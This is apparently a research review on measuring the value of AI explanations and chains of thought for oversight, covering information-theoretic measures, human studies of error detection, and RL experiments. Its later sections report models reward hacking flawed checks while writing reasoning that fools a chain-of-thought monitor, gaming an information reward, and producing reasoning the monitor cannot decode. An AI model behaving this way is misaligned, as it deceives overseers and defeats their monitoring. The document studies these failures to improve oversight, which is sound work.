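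This example treats a missed cheat as being as bad as 20 reviews. That favours the explanation, because it leaves the overseer exactly undecided at the start, which is when an explanation is worth most. If a missed cheat were less bad than 2.5 reviews, the overseer wouldn't review a task even after a remark. If it were worse than 90, they would review everything. In both cases the explanation would still provide 0.110 bits but save nothing.

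A bit count can also understate how useful an explanation is. The overseer in the first section who took a remark to mean a 90% chance of cheating, instead of 40%, gained almost nothing in bits. But both figures are above the 5% threshold, so this overseer reviews the same tasks as a well-calibrated one and incurs the same loss of 0.3 per task. The same is true of the overseer who put the chance at 95%, even though that overseer's log loss was worse than without the explanations.

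### Valuing an explanation by the decision it improves

Guo and colleagues value explanations in this way. An experimenter specifies what the decision-maker doesn't know, the available actions, and a score for each action in each situation. If R(V) is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the information V and always takes the best action, there are three quantities to measure:

- The **theoretic value** is R(X) − R(nothing), where X is everything known about the case. It is the most that anyone could gain by telling cases apart.
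- The **human-complementary value** is R(X) − R(A), where A is the decisions people make without the explanation. It measures what their judgement leaves unused. The explanation's own contribution is R(A,Z) − R(A).
- The **behavioural value** is the difference in actual scores between people who receive the explanation and people who don't, with chance deciding who gets it.

The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation, because Guo and colleagues consider explanations that a program computes from X and the model's prediction. It shows whether any explanation could help with a task. An overseer of a coding agent usually sees less than the agent does, and the corresponding quantity for the overseer is R(X,Z) − R(X), which is the saving of 0.7 per task in the example above.

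Guo and colleagues applied the framework to two earlier studies of people working with an AI's predictions. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's predictions raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, so the choice of words to highlight may account for little of the gain.

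In the other study, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, and no explanation changed their accuracy by more than two points. Guo and colleagues calculate that most of these explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. The experimenters could have found this out beforehand by collecting some decisions without explanations.

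In a third experiment, which is closer to oversight, Guo and colleagues trained one model on data with toxic comments and another on data without them. The auditor, a Qwen model used in place of a person, had to determine whether a model's training data included toxic comments. Each explanation listed the one to five most important concepts for an input. These concepts came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate learned concepts.

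Three concepts gave an ideal auditor all but about 4% of the theoretical value, but the actual auditor's accuracy rose by only 2 points with three concepts and 4 points with five. The actual auditor failed to use most of the available information, so a bit count for an ideal auditor would have greatly overstated how much the concepts helped. The fourth and fifth concepts improved the actual auditor's accuracy even though they gave an ideal auditor almost no new information.

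### When the costs are unknown

To calculate an explanation's value for a decision, someone has to state how bad each outcome would be, and an overseer may not know this for a missed cheat. Some explanations are better than others however bad the outcomes are. In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) studied when one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every decision. Applied to explanations, his result is that explanation A is at least as good as explanation B for every decision about Y exactly when someone could produce B from A without knowing anything more about Y. This process, called garbling, may involve chance.

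A summary of a chain of thought is a garbling of the chain if its writer has seen only the chain. An ideal overseer who has the full chain could write the summary themselves, so the summary can't lead to better decisions than the chain. It is harder to prove the converse, that if no garbling turns explanation A into explanation B, then B is better for some decision. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for questions with two possible answers, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) covers the general case.

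A test in Blackwell's 1951 paper also shows why a higher bit count doesn't guarantee that misbehaviour is easier to catch. Each decision problem corresponds to a convex function, one that curves upwards, of the overseer's probabilities after reading. Explanation A is at least as good as explanation B for every decision if its average is at least as high on all such functions. The bit count uses only one of them, the negative of entropy. An explanation that is at least as good for every decision therefore carries at least as many bits, but one that carries more bits may be worse for the decision at hand.

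The coding agent provides an example. Suppose that instead of sometimes making suspicious remarks, the agent openly confesses to half of its cheats and never confesses falsely. The chance of cheating is then 100% after a confession and 2.6% otherwise. Confessions carry 0.119 bits per task, more than the remarks. The table gives the expected cost per task when the overseer chooses the best tasks to review:

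| Cost of a missed cheat, in reviews | No explanations | Remarks (0.110 bits) | Confessions (0.119 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.525 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Confessions are better when missing a cheat is less bad than doing five extra reviews, and remarks are better when it is as bad as doing between 5 and 90. If missing a cheat is as bad as doing 20 reviews, the overseer catches 50% of the cheats using the explanation with more bits and 80% using the other.

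Overseers often have a fixed number of reviewers rather than a known cost. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore sets a limit on false alarms and measures how much harm a monitor can detect within it. If the limit is 1% of honest tasks, an overseer using remarks can review only some of the tasks that have them and will catch about 13% of the cheats, while one using confessions will catch just over 50%. If the limit is 6.3%, reviewing every task with a remark catches 80%, while reviewing confessions plus a random selection of other tasks catches 53%.

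An ROC curve plots the share of cheats caught against the share of honest tasks flagged. If one explanation's curve is never below another's, the first is at least as useful to any decision-maker, however they weigh missed cheats against false alarms, as *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) notes for predictive models. For a yes-or-no question, this is equivalent to Blackwell's condition, and *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) sketches a proof that the curves are enough to establish it. The curves for remarks and confessions cross where about 4% of honest tasks are flagged, so neither is better for every decision.

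With more than two possible situations, the bits can be far more misleading. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three. In one situation the decision-maker's choice makes no difference, and in each of the other two a different action earns a point. One signal carries 0.66 bits about the situation and another carries 0.31, but the best average score is 3/8 with the first and 1/2 with the second. The first signal mostly reveals whether the decision matters. Even if one signal carries more bits than another no matter how likely each situation is, it can still be worse for some decision.

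### What the bit count adds up

For a yes-or-no label, the number of bits is a weighted total of the savings at every possible cost. Let s(t) be the saving per task, in reviews, for an overseer who reviews a task whenever the chance of misbehaviour is above t. This is the right rule when a missed cheat costs 1/t reviews. Then

I(Y;Z|X) = (1/ln 2) · ∫ s(t)/(1 − t) dt

with t running from 0 to 1. For the coding agent, this gives 0.110 bits for remarks and 0.119 for confessions, as before.

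Bits are therefore a reasonable summary for an overseer with no idea how bad a missed cheat would be. But the weights come from the logarithm, not from anyone's judgement of how bad that would be. Half of the range of t is above 50%, where missing a cheat is less bad than having to do two reviews, and few people who worry about dangerous behaviour would consider a missed cheat so minor. Thresholds above 50% contribute 0.025 of the confessions' 0.119 bits and none of the remarks' 0.110, so remarks would rank higher than confessions without them.

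An experimenter who records an overseer's probabilities can calculate both the log loss and the saving at every threshold, so they don't have to choose between bits and costs in advance. Guo and colleagues note that any rule for scoring actions can be turned into an equivalent rule for scoring probabilities, by giving each stated probability the score of the action it would lead to. Checking every threshold from 0 to 1 is enough to compare two explanations for all possible costs.

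Guo and colleagues suggest reporting a single explanation's value at the worst threshold. This is too strict over the whole range of thresholds, because almost no evidence changes the decision when the threshold is close to 0 or 1, so the value falls to zero. The measure becomes useful if the overseer can narrow down how bad a missed cheat is compared with a review. If a missed cheat is as bad as having to do between 5 and 50 reviews, the remarks save at least 0.10 reviews per task.

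### When the overseer does not know what to look for

Costs and savings can be calculated only if someone has defined the misbehaviour. An overseer who doesn't know which misbehaviour to look for has no labels from which to calculate bits about misbehaviour, I(Y;Z|X). The strongest argument for counting bits about the output, I(O;Z|X), is that they need no labels.

Anwar and colleagues use these bits as a training target, based on one version of the argument. Suppose a new chain of thought contains everything in the old one plus extra text that adds bits about the output. An ideal monitor can then predict every property of the output at least as well as before, measured by log loss, and at least one yes-or-no property better. Its decisions about any property can't get worse either, because it can ignore the extra text.

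The property that improves may be trivial, such as the answer's format. The guarantee also disappears if the new reasoning leaves something out, because a model could drop a warning worth 0.081 bits, add a remark about format worth 1 bit, and still have a higher bit count. And a real monitor may find the longer text harder to interpret and so catch less misbehaviour, even though an ideal monitor would catch more.

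A second version of the argument looks at the uncertainty that remains. If the prompt and the output settle whether the model misbehaved, then for every kind of misbehaviour

H(Y|X,Z) ≤ H(O|X,Z)

An explanation that leaves 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the output leaves at most 0.01 bits about any kind of misbehaviour in it, including kinds nobody has thought of. Counting bits about one known kind of misbehaviour can't provide a bound that covers all the others.

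The assurance is only useful when very little uncertainty remains. A program can contain hundreds of bits, so an explanation that left almost no uncertainty would have to be close to a draft of the program. The explanation that revealed only the model's answer format removed 1 of the 1.081 bits of uncertainty about the output, or 93%, but it removed none of the uncertainty about the dangerous behaviour, which made up the other 0.081 bits.

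## Are people who can predict a model better at catching its mistakes?

An overseer who predicts a model's output correctly can still misjudge that output (elicitation error), so predicting a model well may not make people good at catching its mistakes. Most experiments on this question involve honest errors, such as a wrong price or a false answer, so Y is the label "mistaken or not".

### Pricing apartments with a clear or an opaque model

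Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear regression model, which calculates a price by adding a fixed amount for each unit of each feature. Everyone saw the same eight facts about an apartment. The model used either all eight or only two of them, and participants saw either its formula (a clear model) or only its predictions (an opaque one). The predictions themselves were the same, to the nearest $100,000, for all the apartments but one. The two-feature formula was

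price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first two experiments, participants practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual one, and then estimated the price themselves. A control group had no model.

The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether participants would notice a mistake by the model. The more extreme one had three bathrooms but only one bedroom, in 726 square feet. The model valued it at about $1.5 million because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, and they measured how far each participant's estimate was from the model's.

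The table gives the results in standard deviations, calculated from the paper's test statistics. The last column is for the three-bathroom apartment.

| Experiment | Participants | How much better people predicted the clear two-feature model than the other versions | How much less people corrected clear models than opaque ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices cut to a tenth | 750 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
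| 3. Own estimate before seeing the model | 999 | Not tested | 0.01 |
| 4. No warning | 397 | Not tested | 0.37 |
| 4. Warning about unusual apartments | 403 | Not tested | 0.00 |

Participants predicted the clear two-feature model much better than the other versions. But when the model mispriced an unusual apartment, people who saw a clear model stayed closer to its price than people who saw an opaque one. The difference was fairly small. Based on the paper's variance tables, it was about $37,000 in the first experiment, where the model predicted $1.5 million, and about $6,700 in the second, where it predicted $150,000. For the other unusual apartment, which had two bathrooms and one bedroom, seeing the formula made no clear difference to how far people departed from the model's price.

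The clear eight-feature model was the hardest of the four to predict, yet seeing the formula did not cause significantly more or less harm with eight features than with two. The groups that were best and worst at predicting the model both corrected it too little. This suggests that the harm came from having the formula on the screen rather than from being able to predict the model.

Having a model also led participants in all four groups to overprice the unusual apartments, compared with the control group, which had no model. On ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, and they would have been more accurate still if they had copied its price. Deferring to the model was therefore the best policy on average, but it was the wrong one for the unusual apartments, where a human check mattered.

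### Overload, anchoring and surprise

In the third experiment, participants priced all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model. They then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The difference between clear and opaque models almost disappeared. Pricing an apartment first may make people more likely to notice its odd mix of rooms. These participants also had their own earlier estimate in front of them when they gave their final answer. Participants in the first two experiments instead had their guess at the model's prediction, and someone who has correctly guessed that the model will predict $1.5 million might anchor on that figure.

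The fourth experiment separated these explanations. Participants used only two-feature models and never guessed the predictions, so they had no guess to anchor on. The harm from seeing the formula remained, at 0.37 standard deviations for the three-bathroom apartment and 0.35 for an even smaller one with the same rooms. Half the participants also saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account. With this message, the differences fell to 0.00 and 0.16, and neither was statistically significant.

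Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula overloaded people with information, so that they overlooked the apartment itself. The result fits this account but doesn't prove it, because the message told people both what to notice and what to do about it, which would have helped anyone who had missed the problem for any reason. Writing such a message also requires knowing where the model is likely to fail. The researchers suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, or hiding the formula until someone asks for it.

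Good predictors may also miss mistakes because the mistakes don't surprise them. In the first two experiments, people who saw an opaque model underestimated its price for the three-bathroom apartment, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the missing bedrooms. A prediction of $1.5 million would then have looked odd to them, but not to someone who knew the formula and expected that figure. Lower log loss means less surprise at the model's outputs, so an overseer who relies on surprise as a warning gets no warning of a mistake they predicted.

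### Guessing an AI's decision and making one's own

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared a simulation test with the kind of decision that explanations are supposed to improve. Participants looked at 24 pictures of meals and had to say whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI also judged each meal and was right 75% of the time. It explained itself in one of two ways:

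- Example-based explanations showed four meals that the AI considered similar.
- Rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

In the simulation test, 183 people saw the true fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, 102 different people made their own decisions. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw its recommendations with explanations, switching from one kind of explanation to the other halfway through the session.

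| | Example-based | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses of the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people guessing the AI's decision | 62% | 38% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people making their own decisions | 37% | 63% |

The simulation test did not favor either kind of explanation. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw similar meals were 15 percentage points more likely to decide correctly. They could see, for example, that the AI had matched a plate of churros and chocolate with sweet potato fries and sauce. People making decisions preferred and trusted the rule-based explanations, even though these were worse for catching errors.

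Explanations raised overall accuracy from 68% to 74%, compared with 46% for people with no AI. The gap between the two kinds of explanation on wrong recommendations is less certain, because each person saw only about three errors with each kind, although Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. This gap also doesn't show whether either kind is better than no explanation at exposing errors.

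People were not very good at the simulation test. Since they knew the true fat content, they could have scored 75% by always guessing that the AI would be right. When the AI's explanation contained an error, they guessed its decision correctly only about 40% of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because guessing the AI's decision forces people to study the explanation. People making their own decisions can skip it, and many avoid mental effort when they can. Participants in the simulation test found the rule-based explanations more demanding, so people making decisions may have accepted the recommendation instead of working through the ingredients. In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the example-based explanations, as people in the simulation test had. Thinking aloud may also have forced them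 to pay attention.

If this is right, a simulation test measures what people can learn from an explanation when they have to read it. An overseer who reviews hundreds of outputs a day may read far less closely.

### When a language model explains its answer

Language models usually support their answers with details, which can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with an AI's answers. Adding an explanation raised people's accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2% when the AI's answer was right, and lowered it from 21.8% to 17.2% when the answer was wrong. The last two figures are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.

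Some explanations contained evidence of their own errors. One answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. When an explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, 30.3% of people answered correctly, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had contradictions, so those questions may have been easier. Links to sources also helped. When the model's answer was wrong, people's accuracy was 31.8% with links alone, but adding an explanation lowered it to 23.1%.

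Explanations can also lead people to check less evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on factual claims and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. They could open two pieces of evidence for each claim. People without explanations accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 39% for people given explanations of the AI's verdict and 32% for people given explanations of its uncertainty. Neither difference was significant. But 83% of people without explanations opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of people with explanations.

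*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much better result than Kim and colleagues' study, using questions from the LSAT, an admission test for law schools. People who read a language model's explanations corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, the highest rate among four kinds of support. They answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the model's answers and 55.5% for people who read explanations by experts. The type of question may account for the difference between the studies. An LSAT question contains the information needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check the model's argument, whereas a question about the population of Brazil requires outside knowledge.

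### Finding errors in a chain of thought

The format of an explanation also affects how easily people find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) presented reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats to 50 people. They planted one error in some of the texts and left the others correct.

| Format | Errors located | False alarms on correct reasoning | Chosen as favourite |
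|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Majority answer from several chains | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

As with the meals, people did not catch mistakes best in their favourite format. They located little more than half the errors in it, compared with nearly all of those in a plain chain of thought. The false-alarm rates are less reliable. Each person searched for errors in a single problem, shown in all six formats, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% is probably the difference between about two people and five. The tests also differed slightly between formats, because on one of the three sets of questions the researchers could plant errors in only two formats.

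Some errors are much harder to notice than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave each of 800 people one chain of thought about a moral question with a picture. People reported an error in 69% of the chains that contradicted themselves, 66% of those with invented details, and 39% of those that left out an important step, compared with 15.5% of the chains that had no error. If half the chains contradicted themselves and the rest had no error, a person's verdict would give 0.22 bits about whether a chain contradicted itself. The same calculation for chains that left out a step gives 0.05 bits. Omissions were also the most common error in the unedited reasoning of six models.

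A confident tone made people's odds of reporting an error about 39% lower, without changing how much they trusted the model. People who trusted the model more were less likely to report errors (a correlation of −0.45). Finding an error is a good reason to trust a model less, so this correlation doesn't show that trust makes people careless.

### Does understanding a system make people trust it too much?

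Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested more directly whether understanding can weaken oversight. They asked 48 people to write a job application letter with an AI assistant that offered five suggestions at a time, two of which contained a planted spelling or grammar mistake. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it generated suggestions.

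People who watched the longer video understood the assistant better and found it easier to use. But their letters contained more grammatical errors, and they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system made people trust it more than they should have.

There are reasons to doubt this result. A pilot study with eight people had the opposite result. In that study, 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked were flawed, compared with 22% for the others. In the main study, 42% of those who watched the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group, which could have affected how many grammatical errors they noticed. The researchers also produced the errors by adding a step to the assistant, and they don't list that step among the longer video's topics, so participants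 learned how the assistant worked but not why it made mistakes.

The apartment experiments also give this explanation little support. In the first, participants were slightly more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the opaque eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed its predictions no more closely on ordinary apartments. In the second, the difference in confidence was not significant. Overload and lack of attention explain more of the results. Confidence can still rise without good reason, as it did when Hong and Roth gave people explanations that barely improved their predictions.

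### Teaching people when a model fails

Overseers might do better if they learned to predict a model's mistakes instead of its outputs in general. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked 20 people whether they would rely on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. The participants then read descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them got better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

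Hussein Mozannar and colleagues had earlier found that the same descriptions did not help people answer questions more accurately with the model's assistance. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may know the model is likely to be wrong and still not know the right answer. This matters less to an overseer who can reject an output or pass it to an expert.

The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. The lessons also made people worse at some subjects. On moral scenarios, their accuracy at predicting failures fell from 64% to 12%. Stringham and colleagues think people applied descriptions that didn't fit the questions.

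### Prediction and detection in the same people

None of these studies reports whether the individuals who predicted a model best also caught the most mistakes. The first two apartment experiments come closest, because 1,596 people both guessed the model's predictions and had a chance to correct them. But the published analysis compares groups, and a clear formula could make a whole group better at predicting and worse at correcting even if the best predictors within that group were also its best correctors. Comparing both scores across people who saw the same version of the model would show whether those who predict it better also correct it better.

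Lim and colleagues also tested understanding and error detection in the same people, but they tested understanding of how the reasoning was organised. People were most likely to recognise a change of approach (64%) when the reasoning started from a general template, but they also located the fewest errors in that format. Predicting a model instead requires understanding the rule it follows. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski and colleagues, 2026), people who had fully grasped an algorithm's rule predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy.

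Most participants in these experiments were lay people, and the systems in the two older sets were a short formula and a simulated AI. A professional who uses the same formula every day might not find it overwhelming. Real language models have no short formula to show, and an explanation of such a model could overload an expert too.

Nobody had designed the mistakes to escape the participants' notice, either. A deceptive model could make the errors its overseer is least likely to spot, and the results of Park and colleagues suggest that omissions would work well. But predicting a model may also be more useful when it is deceptive. Anyone who looked carefully could see that the apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom, whereas even an attentive overseer can't see anything wrong with a coding agent that has a hidden trigger phrase, like the one in the second section, until the phrase appears.

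## Do bits in a model's reasoning track what a monitor catches, and does training break the link?

A language model can act as a monitor and read every chain of thought that a busy coding agent writes, which no person could do. The previous section's studies of human readers mostly involved honest mistakes, but training can teach a target model to misbehave. If the monitor's verdicts affect the reward, training can also teach the model to write reasoning that the monitor will pass. Anwar and colleagues, who proved the bound on uplift, trained models under these conditions. They tracked both the information in the models' reasoning and how often a monitor judged that reasoning correctly.

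### Three tasks with a flawed reward

The experiments used reinforcement learning. The target model, with 7 billion parameters, attempted each problem 16 times, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. An automatic check gave the scores, and in each task the check had a flaw:

- In the coding task, which the first section mentioned, it ran only the two visible tests and not the hidden third.
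- In the mathematics task, it accepted the correct answer or any negative number. The problems were very hard, and the instructions hinted that negative answers earned more.
- In the formalisation task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The check tested only whether the result was valid Lean, so a trivial statement could pass. A separate language model judged whether the translation was faithful.

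The monitor was another 7-billion-parameter model. It read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the output, and reported whether the target model was cheating. Anwar and colleagues compared four rewards:

1. the flawed check alone;
2. the flawed check plus a bonus when the monitor reported no cheating, which puts pressure on the reasoning;
3. the same as the second, plus a reward for information in the reasoning;
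4. the same as the second, plus a bonus when the monitor's verdict was correct, which requires knowing whether the model really cheated.

For comparison, they also trained models with a sound check and no monitor.

### Cheating behind ordinary-looking reasoning

The table gives averages over the last 100 training steps for the first two rewards and the sound check. The last column is the estimated information that the reasoning carries about the output, I(O;Z|X), converted to bits per output token.

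| Task | Reward | Cheated | Correct | Monitor accuracy | Estimated bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Sound check | 7.0% | 78.3% | 92.1% | 0.022 |
| Code | Flawed check | 95.7% | 3.3% | 92.5% | 0.003 |
| Code | Flawed check and monitor | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% | 0.006 |
| Mathematics | Sound check | 2.6% | 23.6% | 90.2% | −0.016 |
| Mathematics | Flawed check | 99.1% | 0.6% | 31.9% | −0.167 |
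| Mathematics | Flawed check and monitor | 96.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% | −0.231 |
| Lean | Sound check | 7.2% | 34.1% | 78.7% | 0.027 |
| Lean | Flawed check | 85.1% | 13.6% | 16.0% | 0.027 |
| Lean | Flawed check and monitor | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.033 |

On mathematics and Lean, the monitor's accuracy collapsed under the flawed check alone, although that reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. The models wrote what looked like a genuine attempt and then gave an output that exploited the flaw. Anwar and colleagues report that the estimated information also fell on both tasks. The fall is clear for mathematics. For Lean, the final estimate was no lower than with the sound check, though a repeat with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model showed a small fall during training, from 0.045 to 0.036 bits per token.

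The coding task showed the opposite pattern under the flawed check. The reasoning contained almost no information, but the monitor was right 92.5% of the time. The model cheated so often that flagging every attempt would have been right 95.7% of the time. The monitor was also told to treat the lack of a detailed general solution as cheating, so sparse reasoning was enough for it to flag an attempt. The information estimate compares attempts at the same problem, so it will be close to zero if nearly all of them cheat in the same way.

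When the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, the coding model cheated less for about 400 steps. It then learned to write reasoning that the monitor accepted and resumed cheating. By the end of training, the monitor's accuracy on every task was within four percentage points of what it would have scored by never flagging anything.

### How closely information and accuracy moved together

Anwar and colleagues correlated the two quantities over the course of training. They calculated the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, within a moving window of about 500 steps and averaged the results. They also calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, over the whole run.

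| Task | Pearson, monitor pressure | Pearson, information reward added | Spearman, monitor pressure | Spearman, information reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Mathematics | 0.48 | −0.12 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Lean | 0.08 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.42 |

Under monitor pressure, the estimate predicted the monitor's accuracy well on code, fairly well on mathematics and not at all on Lean.

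Even the 0.84 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Each series is a smoothed average over several training runs, and any two quantities that fall during the same run will correlate, whatever makes them fall. The monitor's accuracy also depends heavily on how often the model cheats, since a monitor that passes everything becomes less accurate whenever cheating rises. And the correlation compares stages of training, so it doesn't show that the monitor did better on the attempts whose reasoning carried more bits. An experimenter could test this by sorting the attempts from one stage by their estimated bits and checking whether the monitor caught a larger share of the cheats in the upper half than in the lower half.

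### Paying the model for information

The third reward scores each attempt with the estimate from an earlier section, which compares the output's probability after its own chain of thought with its average probability over all 16 chains. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the other 15. The average is 0.144, so the attempt scores log₂(0.8/0.144), or about 2.5 bits. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after all 16 chains, the score is zero, because its own chain makes it no more predictable than the others do.

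Anwar and colleagues divide the result by the length of the output, so that long outputs don't get a larger reward, then multiply it by a constant and cap it. The division may explain why some averages in the first table are negative, which true mutual information can't be, because a short output with a negative score now counts for more than a long one with a positive score. The averages can still rank training runs, but they are no longer amounts of information and can't be compared between models. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the estimate on code was almost a hundred times smaller, and the researchers had to rescale the reward to match.

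The table compares the information reward with the bonus for correct verdicts. Both runs also include the flawed check and the monitor's verdict.

| Task | Added reward | Cheated | Correct | Monitor accuracy | Estimated bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Information | 11.9% | 71.2% | 88.9% | 0.043 |
| Code | Correct verdicts | 5.5% | 79.3% | 94.4% | 0.023 |
| Mathematics | Information | 1.3% | 19.0% | 94.3% | 0.100 |
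| Mathematics | Correct verdicts | 0.7% | 25.6% | 94.4% | −0.014 |
| Lean | Information | 25.8% | 23.3% | 51.2% | 0.085 |
| Lean | Correct verdicts | 6.3% | 31.9% | 80.8% | 0.026 |

The information reward sharply reduced cheating on every task without using any labels, probably because a model could no longer earn full reward by hiding its cheating behind honest-looking reasoning. A model that cheats openly loses the monitor's bonus, and one that writes a genuine solution but outputs something else loses the information reward, because its reasoning no longer predicts its output. A model that can solve the problem earns all the rewards by solving it and describing its solution.

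The reward therefore worked mainly by preventing cheating, and the results provide little evidence about whether it helped the monitor catch the remaining cheating. On mathematics, only 1.3% of attempts involved cheating, so a monitor that never flagged anything would have been right 98.7% of the time, more often than the actual monitor was.

The estimate was also a poor guide for choosing between runs, because on each of the three tasks the run with the most estimated information did not have the most accurate monitor. On Lean, the estimate was higher in the run with plain monitor pressure, where the monitor was right 0.8% of the time, than in the run with a bonus for correct verdicts, where the monitor was right 80.8% of the time.

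Anwar and colleagues interpret the weaker correlations as a success, because the reward kept the reasoning informative under pressure and so information and accuracy no longer fell together. That is probably part of the explanation, but accuracy also stayed fairly steady on code and mathematics, which left less variation to correlate with information. However, some of the added information was of no use to the monitor. On code, the information estimate was about twice as high as with the sound check, yet the monitor was slightly less accurate. A 3-billion-parameter model with too large an information reward wrote very simple reasoning and often failed to produce any working code, while its information score stayed high.

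Training with a sound check worked well without any reward for the reasoning. Monitors were 92%, 90% and 79% accurate on the three tasks, and the models gave more correct answers than those trained with the information reward. Developers who can repair a flawed check should do that first. The information reward is meant for tasks that lack an easy and reliable check, such as formalisation. It worked least well on formalisation, though it still cut cheating there from 98% to 26%.

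### Copied answers and private codes

A model can most easily make its output predictable from its reasoning by writing the output there first. Anwar and colleagues checked whether their trained models did this. On code, the complete output never appeared in the reasoning. On mathematics, it appeared in 76% of cases, compared with 84% with the sound check. Such rates are unsurprising because people and models usually reach an answer before stating it. On Lean, copying rose from zero to 53%. The model wrote draft translations, typically a little over halfway through its reasoning, and sometimes corrected them.

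Removing the copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points on any task, so copying doesn't explain the results. For Lean, the drafts often contained the text whose faithfulness was in question, yet the monitor's accuracy was 51% with the drafts and 52% without them. Its problem there looks like elicitation error, a failure to judge an output correctly, which more information about the output can't fix.

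These models may not have known how their reward worked. In a harsher test, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, on difficult science questions and told it about the reward. In one prompt, they told it that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. In another, they described the estimator and how to exploit it. The share of reasoning chains that stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55% with the first prompt and to 26% with the second. An AI judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of attempts.

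Anwar and colleagues consider the effect on the estimate too small to matter. However, the estimate was 26% higher with the first prompt than with the ordinary one, nearly as large as the 31% increase that the information reward produced over training on the task alone. The model also answered more questions correctly with the first prompt, so the copying may not have caused the higher estimate. Repetition alone shouldn't raise the score when all 16 attempts give the same answer.

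A more serious weakness is that the estimate uses the target model's own probabilities, so text that only the target model can interpret counts in full. In another experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model solved simple equations and received a higher reward if the monitor wrongly expected it to fail. The model learned to leave steps out when there was no reward for information. When that reward was added, the model stopped misleading the monitor in one of five runs, misled it part of the time in three, and wrote reasoning that the monitor could not decode in the fifth. The fifth run had by far the highest information estimate, though the model could no longer solve most of the equations.

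Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the estimate with another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's, but did not try it. This would reward usable information, meaning the information that a particular reader can extract.

### Rating the text

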